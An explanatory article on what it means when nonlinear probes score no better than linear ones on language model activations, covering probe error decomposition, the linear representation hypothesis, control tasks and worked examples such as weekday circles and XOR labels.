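# What it means when nonlinear probes do no better than linear ones on model activations

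## Probes, activations and a typical tie

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train on the internal state of a larger neural network, usually to find out whether that state carries certain information. They might test whether a language model's internal state separates true statements from false ones, or nouns from verbs. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in that state by a weight and add up the products. Others have a hidden layer and can fit patterns that a weighted sum can't. In many studies, researchers train both kinds on the same data, find that the more flexible probe scores no higher, and conclude that the network represents the property linearly.

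Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that a substantial part of the literature assumes linear representation to justify methods for reading and steering models, without testing the assumption in the case at hand. Comparing the scores of a linear and a nonlinear probe seems an easy way to test it, but how much a tie supports the assumption depends on what else could have produced it.

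### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. The length of this vector is its dimension, d, which is typically about 2,000 to 4,000 in small open models. Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture. Most probing work on transformers takes activations from the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (2026) describes as the running sum to which every block adds its output.

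Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a general tool and compared it to a thermometer that takes readings at many places without disturbing what it measures. The procedure has hardly changed since. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The network's weights stay frozen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the procedure formally and points out that the score depends on the probe and the labelled dataset as well as on the network.

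A probe's score has to come from examples it was not trained on. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, used 8,192 activation values per example and only 100 examples, so a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Where labelled examples are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat until every part has served as the test set, and average the results.

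The usual linear probe is logistic regression. Write h for the activation vector and K for the number of classes. For each class k the probe computes a score

sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where wₖ is a vector of d weights and bₖ a constant. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and predicts the class with the highest one. Training looks for the weights that give the correct labels high probability, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. As Alain and Bengio point out, this is a convex problem, so the training procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

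The usual nonlinear comparison is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. With one hidden layer it computes

a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

s = W₂a + b₂

and then applies the same softmax to s. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and this step is what makes the probe nonlinear. Training is no longer convex, so the result can depend on the random starting weights, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

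An MLP probe with two ReLU hidden units per class can reproduce any linear probe exactly, because w · h = ReLU(w · h) − ReLU(−w · h). The best MLP of that width is therefore at least as good as the best linear probe. If an MLP still scores lower on test data, the cause is its training or the limited sample, not information missing from the activations.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a probe labels correctly. It means little without a baseline. If three quarters of the examples belong to one class, a probe that has learned nothing can be 75% accurate by always predicting that class.

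Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving every class the same weight. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) defines it using precision (P), the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are right, and recall (R), the share of that class's true members that the probe finds. The F1 of a class is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all classes. A probe that guesses at random in proportion to the class frequencies gets a macro-F1 of about 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

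For two-class tasks, many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0.

### Student misconceptions in six models

A tie is a result in which the nonlinear probe does not measurably outperform the linear one. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, November 2026) shows how a tie arises in practice. It examines whether language models carry information about the mistakes that students make in mathematics. Its main dataset, Eedi, consists of multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers are labelled with the misconception behind them. One question asks for the solution of 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, which is 10 ≤ n. A student who picks 2 ≤ n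 has probably applied the same operation where the inverse was needed, and the probe has to predict that label.

Eedi has 4,370 labelled wrong answers spread over 1,604 misconceptions, most of which occur once or twice. Kavuri and colleagues kept the 23 misconceptions with at least 15 examples each, which left 565 examples from 391 questions.

They ran these through six open models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters. In the stem+option condition, the model saw the question and one wrong answer, and the activation came from the last token of the answer. In the stem-only condition, the model saw just the question, and the activation came from its last token. They trained separate probes at every layer, using five-fold cross-validation in which the test questions came only from topics absent from training. The linear probe was logistic regression. The MLP had 128 hidden units and trained for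 a fixed 20 passes through the data.

In the stem+option condition, the linear probes reached 41% to 47% accuracy, compared with 9.6% for always naming the most common misconception. Their macro-F1 was 0.330 to 0.389, compared with 0.043 for chance. The stem-only scores were slightly lower.

Kavuri and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a second dataset, ConceptKT, which labels each word problem with the mathematical concept it requires, such as simple interest or relative speed. They kept the 25 most common concepts. The 3,846 questions have four wrong answers each, which gives 15,384 examples. The table shows the macro-F1 at the best layer, with the linear probe first and the MLP second.

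| Model | Misconceptions, stem+option | Misconceptions, stem-only | Concepts, stem+option | Concepts, stem-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.371 / 0.359 | 0.351 / 0.334 | 0.734 / 0.761 | 0.786 / 0.807 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.349 / 0.347 | 0.348 / 0.341 | 0.729 / 0.761 | 0.781 / 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.360 / 0.340 | 0.344 / 0.325 | 0.741 / 0.766 | 0.771 / 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.330 / 0.342 | 0.327 / 0.305 | 0.763 / 0.784 | 0.789 / 0.807 |
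| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.342 / 0.318 | 0.308 / 0.292 | 0.734 / 0.761 | 0.788 / 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.389 / 0.366 | 0.346 / 0.341 | 0.755 / 0.774 | 0.797 / 0.804 |

On the misconceptions task, the MLP scored below the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The differences ranged from −0.024 to +0.012 and averaged about −0.013. In their abstract, Kavuri and colleagues take this to suggest that the information is "linearly accessible". In the appendix they more cautiously write that a larger probe or more data might still exploit nonlinear structure, and that 565 examples may be few enough for an MLP to overfit. Scores on this task also varied between folds, with a standard deviation of up to 0.09, several times the largest difference between the probes.

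On concepts, the MLP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that this information too is "largely linearly accessible", because the gain is small compared with how far the linear probe scores above chance. How small the gain looks depends on what it is compared with. For Gemma-2-2B in the stem+option condition, it is about 4% of the linear probe's margin above chance and about 10% of the gap between the linear probe's score and a perfect one. It is also a little awkward that they reach nearly the same conclusion on another dataset, where the MLP almost always scored lower.

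The two datasets cannot show that more data brings out a nonlinear advantage, because they differ in task as well as size. The misconception probes predict something specific to one wrong answer, while the concept probes predict something about the question as a whole. The concept probes also had an easier test, because the test questions were new but their topics were not necessarily new.

The second dataset is also smaller than it looks. In the stem-only condition the prompt contains no answer, so the four examples from one question have the same activation and the same label. The 15,384 examples therefore contain at most 3,846 distinct inputs, and the repeats add no information for training a probe. In the stem+option condition the four activations differ, but their prompts share a question and they have the same label. Eedi has a milder form of the same problem. In 53 of its 391 questions,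 two wrong answers are labeled with different misconceptions, and no stem-only probe of any kind can tell them apart.

The length of training also differed. With 452 training examples (four fifths of 565) and the batch size of 64 that Kavuri and colleagues used, 20 passes update the MLP's weights roughly 150 times, compared with more than 3,800 times on the concept data. The MLP had 128 hidden units and needed only 46 to copy a 23-class linear probe, so its small deficits on Eedi are either noise or a sign that training stopped before the MLP reached the best fit it could express. Too few examples, too few updates and a truly linear signal would all produce much the same scores.

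### Other ties, and a result that only resembles one

Researchers often take a tie between linear and nonlinear probes as evidence that a signal is linear. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers in four models. Their MLP probe beat the linear one by 0.037 AUROC on average. In 15 of 16 conditions its score fell within the overlap of the confidence intervals, and they call the signal "dominantly linear". But each test set held 200 statements, and the intervals around the linear scores on the main one were about 0.12 wide, so a gain of 0.037 would have been hard to detect. Mishra and colleagues warn, when describing their statistics, that overlapping intervals do not show that two conditions are equal.

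*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) shows a clearer sign of trouble. It compares linear and MLP probes for hallucination detection in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. In 12 of its 18 comparisons, the two probes' AUROC scores are within 0.01 of each other. But for Mistral on mixed-language prompts, the linear probe scored 0.893 and the MLP 0.699. An MLP should be able to reproduce what a linear probe does, so a gap this large means it did not fit the data properly. Its failure to beat the linear probe is therefore not evidence about the activations. It also casts some doubt on the paper's near-ties, if the same training recipe produced them.

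Papers also report that nonlinear probes "led to the same conclusions" as linear ones, which does not always mean that the two tied in accuracy. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports this of its MLP probes. The MLPs raised accuracy, but the ranking of the models and the layers at which accuracy rose and fell stayed the same. That is a fair reason to use linear probes for comparing layers.

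### The usual inference

Put as an argument, the reasoning from a tie goes like this:

1. If the activations held information about the label beyond what a linear probe can extract, the MLP probe would have scored higher.
2. The MLP probe did not score higher.
3. So there was nothing more to find, and the network represents the property linearly.

Step 1 fails if the MLP's size, regularisation or training kept it from fitting the pattern. It also fails if the MLP could represent the pattern but would need many more labelled examples to learn it.

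Step 2 is an observation, but an uncertain one, since noise can shrink a real difference and a small test set can hide it.

The conclusion can be wrong even when the tie would persist with unlimited data (a population gap of zero). Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that with enough dimensions, nearly any smooth property becomes linearly readable, even from random features. A tie may also hold only for one choice of label and dataset, and become a gap when a researcher defines the property slightly differently. Belinkov stresses that a probe's score shows only that activations correlate with a label, not whether the network uses that information.

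## Linear decoding, linear encoding and the gap between probes

When researchers write that a network represents a property linearly, they may mean any of four things. For one network, layer, property and dataset, the claim could be that:

1. Some linear probe predicts the property better than chance. The property is then linearly decodable.
2. No function of the activations predicts the property better than the best linear probe. The population gap is then zero.
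3. The network writes the property along a direction or into a small subspace, and a change there has the expected effect on what the network goes on to compute. The property is then linearly encoded.
4. The network relies on that encoding to produce the behaviour that the researchers want to explain.

A tie between linear and nonlinear probes is direct evidence only about the population gap. Conclusions about encoding or use need other evidence, because none of the first three claims implies the next.

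### Decoding, encoding and use

A property can be linearly decodable even when a nonlinear probe does much better. Suppose one activation holds the outdoor temperature, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label is "uncomfortable", meaning below 0.2 or above 0.7. Half of all days are uncomfortable, so always guessing the same label is 50% accurate. A linear probe can set only one cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.7, it misclassifies only the cold days and is 80% accurate. A nonlinear probe can use both cut-offs and reach 100%.

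The population gap can also be zero for a property that the network doesn't encode. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, mention a dataset in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe trained to predict gender on such data can detect the language of the text instead. If the activations carried the language and no other information about gender, no function could beat a linear probe for language, even though the network would not have represented gender. The gap is also zero when activations carry no information about a label, because no probe can beat guessing, so a tie near chance means very little.

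Encoding a feature linearly also doesn't imply that the network uses it in a given task. For example, a network might encode the language of a text along one direction, so that pushing the activations along it switches the output from English to French. The network may not use that direction when it judges whether a film review is positive.

Results from trained networks give reasons to doubt that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it. Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe this strong form of the assumption behind probing in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a Gemma model carries a linearly decodable signal of whether an earlier gain or loss was realised, but moving the activations along that direction did not reliably change the risks the model took. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice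 Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, probes could read the count from final-layer tokens that no longer affected the answer, but recovered little from middle-layer tokens that did affect it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Lee and colleagues trace the current popularity of the term "linear representation hypothesis" to Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This could mean that every feature a network uses is a direction (the strong version) or that some are (the weak version). A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but hardly anything could refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

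The 2022 wording had another problem, which Chris Olah describes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It ran together the idea that each feature is one-dimensional and the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thinks that only the mathematical idea matters much. On this account, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. For one-dimensional features,

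h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ its intensity. A feature may also occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Olah considers a further requirement, that a linear function can recover each feature's intensity up to some noise, but is not confident that it belongs in the definition.

That requirement does not follow from addition alone. For example, a network with two activations could encode three features, at most one of which is present at a time, by adding (2, 0) for the first, (0, 2) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. The point (1, 1) is halfway between the other two, so any linear score gives it the average of their scores and can't rank it above both. If the four possible cases (one for each feature, and one for none) are equally common, no linear probe for the third feature beats the 75% accuracy of always answering "absent", while a nonlinear probe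 gets 100%. A measured gap between linear and nonlinear probes is therefore not evidence against linear encoding, at least in Olah's sense.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares how many dimensions linear and nonlinear decoders need when a network stores m features by addition and at most k are present at once. For a nonlinear decoder, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. A linear decoder needs roughly k² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, even if it only has to classify features as present or absent. With a number of dimensions between these two limits, a network could store features by addition and still hold information that nonlinear probes can recover and linear ones miss.

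Park and colleagues distinguish three versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the subspace version, the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between those for "queen" and "king". In the measurement version, a linear probe can give the probability that a concept applies. In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector changes one concept without changing unrelated ones.

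They prove that these versions are connected, using the way a language model produces its output. The model has a vector γ(y) for each word y, and it gives that word a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the final activation vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

which is linear in λ. If the differences for all male-female pairs are parallel, one direction predicts the choice within every pair.

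If the label is the model's own choice between two words, and the probe receives λ, then the architecture ensures that no MLP can beat the best linear probe, whatever the network has learned. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs cover only this last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

Decoding and encoding also involve different vectors. Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to its activations to encode the feature, from its probe vector, the weights that recover the feature. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for cats and (1, 1) for happiness. The weights (1, −1) recover cats perfectly, because their dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and their dot product with (1, 1) is 0. Yet this probe vector points 45 degrees away from the representation vector for cats. Adding it to the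 activations to strengthen the cat feature would also reduce happiness, since (1, −1) is twice the cat vector minus the happiness vector.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) regard the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims about different objects, because a vector that the network adds and a probe's weights can't be equated without choosing a geometry. If a researcher rewrites the activations h as Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, an added vector v becomes Av, while the probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w).

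Lee and colleagues propose a testable version. They fix the model, layer, feature and dataset, and call the feature linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. This doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, which would take an intervention to find out. Their test includes no nonlinear probe, so with a tolerance of 10%, a linear probe that is 95% accurate passes even if an MLP is 99% accurate. The misconception probes of Kavuri and colleagues, which were wrong more than half the time, would fail any reasonably strict tolerance, whether or not linear and nonlinear probes did equally well.

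### What a measured gap consists of

A comparison between probes measures the scores of two trained classifiers on a finite test set. To see how this relates to the population gap, imagine an unlimited supply of new test examples, and write

- S* for the best score that any function of the activations could get,
- L* for the best score that any linear probe could get,
- S for the score of the trained nonlinear probe,
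- L for the score of the trained linear probe.

The population gap is S* − L*. It can't be negative, because linear probes are among the functions that S* covers. The nonlinear probe's shortfall is S* − S and the linear probe's shortfall is L* − L, and neither of these can be negative either. Simple rearrangement gives

S − L = (S* − L*) − (S* − S) + (L* − L)

A real test set is finite, so the observed difference also includes some noise:

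measured gap = population gap − nonlinear shortfall + linear shortfall + test noise

This holds for any score where higher is better, such as accuracy, macro-F1 or AUROC, although the size of each term depends on the score.

Learning theory offers a finer breakdown of error. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* extended the older split between approximation and estimation error to cover training that stops short of the optimum. Kakade's *Optimization for Big data* describes the three resulting parts. Approximation error is the distance between the best function in a chosen family and the best function of any kind. Estimation error comes from choosing a function from a finite sample, and optimisation error comes from an algorithm that doesn't fully fit that sample.

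In these terms, the population gap is the approximation error of linear probes. The nonlinear shortfall can contain all three parts, because an MLP may have too few hidden units, too few examples or too few training steps. The linear shortfall is mostly estimation error, since training a logistic regression to its optimum is easy. *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025) analyses how finite samples distort the subspace that a linear probe recovers. Regularisation can add to the shortfall, as can a mismatch between the probe's training loss and the score researchers report.

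If the measured gap is zero, the population gap equals the MLP's shortfall from the best possible function minus the linear probe's shortfall from the best linear probe, give or take noise. Suppose the best possible function is 90% accurate and the best linear probe is 85% accurate. Trained on limited data, the MLP reaches 84% and the linear probe 83%. The researchers see a one-point gap, well within the noise of most test sets, and call it a tie, although the population gap is five points. A tie therefore puts no useful upper limit on how accurate a better probe might be, unless there is some reason to believe that the MLP came close to the best possible function.

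A badly fitted linear probe causes the opposite error. Suppose the best accuracy any function could reach is 85%, and a linear probe could reach it, so the population gap is zero. If heavy regularisation holds the linear probe at 79% while the MLP gets 83%, researchers see a four-point gap and may report a nonlinear representation. This mistake is usually easier to catch, because they can tune the linear probe and see whether the gap closes.

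The nonlinear probe often has the larger shortfall because larger families of functions tend to need more data. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) cautions that this trade-off is not universal, so any claim about which probe has the larger shortfall in a given experiment needs evidence.

Standardising the activations can also change the measured gap between linear and nonlinear probes without changing the information the activations carry. An invertible linear transformation leaves the population gap unchanged, because a linear probe can undo it by adjusting its weights. But Yao and colleagues note that such transformations, apart from rotations and the like, affect the usual penalty on large weights.

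### Two Gaussian classes

In one textbook case the population gap is exactly zero. Suppose the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations spread and vary together. Up to a constant, the log of each class's density is

−½(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The best possible classifier uses the log-odds, which subtract one such expression from the other. The term −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in both and cancels. What remains is

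log-odds = w · h + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where b collects everything that doesn't depend on h. Logistic regression has exactly this form, so with enough data it reaches the optimum and no MLP can do better. This doesn't make the score high. With a single activation, means of 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 1 and equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is 84%, for linear probes and for everything else. The remaining errors come from the overlap between the classes, and no probe can remove them.

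If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. Suppose both classes have a mean of 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 3. The class with the larger spread is then more likely when h is above 1.57 or below −1.57. A probe with access to h² can use both cut-offs and gets 74% right, while the best linear probe can use only one and gets 62%. Logistic regression on h does no better than chance, because the class means are equal and its loss is therefore lowest with a weight of zero.

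### Seven weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would normally be reducible, as would a code with a separate direction for each dog breed. They searched with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another.

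In an idealised version, day k sits at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). A linear probe for Monday can use Monday's own vector as its weights. It then gives Monday a score of 1, Sunday and Tuesday 0.62, and the other days less, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. The same method works for every other day, so a linear probe can name the day with 100% accuracy, and an MLP can at best match it, even with more data. A researcher would still be wrong to conclude that the model stores the day along a single direction. On Olah's account the representation is still linear, since each day has its own direction within the plane.

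With the same activations, the label could instead be 1 for Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday and 0 for the other days. A straight line through the circle always cuts off a run of neighbouring days, and in any such run the 1s outnumber the 0s by at most one. The best linear probe therefore classifies five of the seven days correctly (71%), while an MLP can get all seven right.

This gap depends on the days differing only within the plane. Real activations have thousands of dimensions. If the seven days also differ slightly in other directions, they can span six dimensions, and a linear probe can then separate them under any labelling.

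Engels and colleagues also tested whether the circle affects the models' answers. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Weekdays therefore meet the definition of linear encoding in these two models, with a plane in place of a single direction. GPT-2 also has the circle but answers only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

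Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B encodes the starting month on a circle but does not use the circle to do calendar arithmetic. For the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When they replaced part of the activation in a months question with the corresponding part from the prompt "6+8=", the model tended to answer February. The model does the addition at the last token in layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

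It is also unclear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. When they steered an early layer around the circle, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has something closer to seven discrete states. Probes trained to classify the day could not have settled this, because a straight line can separate one day from the rest equally well whether the days are discrete states or arcs of a continuous ring.

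### An XOR label

The standard example of a pattern that linear probes miss is a label that depends on whether two binary features agree. Let the features x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the label be 1 when they differ. Neither feature alone helps predict the label.

The four combinations form the corners of a square, with equal labels at opposite corners. For any linear score, the two corners labelled 1 have the same total as the two labelled 0, so no cut-off can put both 1s above it and both 0s below. The best a linear probe can do is three corners out of four. An MLP needs only two hidden units to get all four right, since

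ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

is 2 when the features differ and 0 when they agree. In terms of accuracy, the population gap is 25 points.

Logistic regression does not find the 75% solution, because its loss is lowest when all weights are zero. The slope of the loss there is proportional to the difference between the two class means, which is zero because both means are at the centre of the square. Since the loss is convex, this point is a minimum. The fitted probe gives every example a probability of one half and is right half the time. In a finite sample the corners are never quite equally common, so the weights differ slightly from zero and the probe tends to classify the over-represented corners correctly.

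A researcher who compared this probe with a well-trained MLP would measure a gap of 50 points. Half of that is the population gap. The other half is linear shortfall, which more data would not remove, because logistic regression minimises log loss and not the number of errors. When performance is measured in log loss, the fitted probe is the best linear probe, so the entire gap is a population gap.

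If the network also computes the product x₁x₂ and writes it as a third activation, a linear probe can always get the label right. The product is −1 when the features differ and 1 when they agree, so the probe needs only a weight of −1 on the product and zero on the other activations. The population gap falls from 25 points to zero, although the activations carry no more information about the label than before. Experiments on real activations are needed to find out whether trained models have such product terms, and whether their presence means that the model computed them for a purpose.

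## Control tasks, selectivity and the dispute over probe capacity

A tie is weak evidence if the MLP probe lacked the capacity to beat the linear one. Many of the natural language processing researchers who argued about probe capacity in 2019 and 2020 worried instead that a large probe could score well by learning the task from its labelled examples, so that a high score would be weak evidence about the network. The tools they built to measure capacity are also useful for checking whether an MLP probe that tied with a linear one had enough capacity to do better.

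### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words have the same tag nearly every time they occur. A probe that can identify each word can therefore memorise its usual tag, even if the network does not represent grammar.

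To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built a control task with the same inputs and 45 possible tags as the real task. For each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type), they drew one tag at random, using the tag frequencies of the real data, and gave it to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. If they drew the past-tense verb tag for "dog", every "dog" in the training and test data has that label. Knowing the label of "dog" doesn't help predict the label of "cat", so a probe has to memorise the words one by one. It has to guess the labels of words that never occurred in training, which limits the accuracy any probe can reach.

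A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that are both accurate and selective, because memorisation is then less likely to explain the accuracy.

### Part-of-speech tagging on ELMo

The experiment used the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of transformer blocks. The probes were trained on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English text. The table shows accuracy in percent. The "rank 10" probe is linear but compresses the activations to ten numbers before computing its 45 scores.

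| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All five probes are within half a point of each other on the real tags but up to 29 points apart on the control task.

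Cutting the number of hidden units made the MLP more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also helped. So did training on fewer sentences, probably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of random labels. Each of these methods worked only at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it did not make the MLPs consistently more selective. Stopping training early made little difference for part-of-speech tagging.

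The 0.1-point difference between the linear probe and the large MLP is effectively a tie. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) later trained MLPs with two hidden layers on the same data. For ELMo's second layer, changing the random seed moved the accuracy by more than 0.1 points, from 97.31% to 97.48%.

### What spare capacity says about the tie

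The large MLP memorised random labels far better than the linear probe did, so a lack of capacity for memorising words can't explain the tie. A shortage of data is also an unlikely explanation, because the training set has about 950,000 words and ELMo's activations have 1,024 dimensions, or more than 900 examples per dimension. By contrast, the misconception experiment of Kavuri and colleagues had more dimensions than training examples.

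The two smallest probes, the rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with 10 hidden units, differ mainly in the MLP's ReLU, so comparing them isolates the effect of the nonlinearity. Both reduce 1,024 activations to ten numbers and turn these into 45 scores, so each has about 10,700 weights, compared with about 46,000 for the ordinary linear probe. The ReLU raised accuracy on the control task by 16.6 points, so it was clearly having an effect, but it raised accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags by only 0.2 points.

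This is better evidence than most ties between linear and nonlinear probes have, but the control task tests the probe on only one kind of pattern. Its labels depend only on the word, words are easy to identify from ELMo's first layer, and common words provide many training examples each. An MLP could pass this test and still miss, for example, an XOR of two faint features of the context. It could also fail because of other faults in its design or training.

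The two kinds of probe also make different errors, which the overall scores don't show. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, while the linear probes were better at singular proper nouns, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", which the MLPs often labelled as plural. If each kind of probe is reliably better at something, a probe that combined their strengths could probably beat both. The population gap may therefore be larger than the 0.1 points they measured.

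On a harder task, the nonlinear probes did better than the simple one. For each word in a sentence, the probe had to find the word it depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". The simple probe was bilinear, meaning it scored a pair of words by multiplying their activations together through a weight matrix. It was 89.0% accurate, compared with 92.3% for an MLP with one hidden layer and 93.9% for an MLP with two. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function cannot extract.

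They then chose new settings for each probe, with selectivity as a criterion. The bilinear probe now reached 91.0% and the MLP with one hidden layer 90.5%, so the MLP went from leading by 3.3 points to trailing by 0.5. Only the MLP with two hidden layers stayed ahead of the bilinear probe, by 1.8 points. Anyone who compared just the bilinear probe and the smaller MLP at these settings would have reported a tie. Researchers who want to know whether a nonlinear probe can find more than a linear one should therefore tune the nonlinear probe for the highest possible accuracy rather than for selectivity.

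### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the label and R the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but no probe's expected log loss can be lower than it. Subtracting the probe's log loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the activations. A more accurate probability model gives a tighter bound, and its complexity is irrelevant.

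On this view, a tie consists of two lower bounds that happen to coincide. The true value could be well above both.

Pimentel and colleagues also used the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

so computing something from data can't add information about the label. Applied to a language model, the argument goes as follows:

1. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so they hold no more information about the label than the sentence does.
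2. If different inputs always produce different activations, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from them, so they hold no less information either.
3. The activations and the sentence therefore hold exactly the same information about the label.

The assumption in step 2 is mild, because a space of real-valued vectors has room to give every sentence its own point, if we ignore the limited precision of computers. A perfect probe would get the same result from any network that gives each sentence its own point, trained or not. It would measure only how well the sentence determines the label, and nothing about the network's representations.

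This also makes a population gap of exactly zero a very strong claim. If the activations preserve the whole input, the best possible function of them scores as well as the best possible method applied to the input itself. A gap of zero would then mean that no method can label the input more accurately than a linear probe on that layer. The misconception probes of Kavuri and colleagues were wrong more than half the time, and it is hard to believe that no method could do better with the same text. Researchers who infer linearity from a tie presumably mean something weaker, such as that no probe of reasonable size could extract more.

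Pimentel and colleagues had several objections to control tasks. A control task gives each word one fixed label, but real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which is nothing like tagging real language. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words to learn a language. They thought the MLPs' mislabelling of "Systems" called for a better probe rather than a weaker one.

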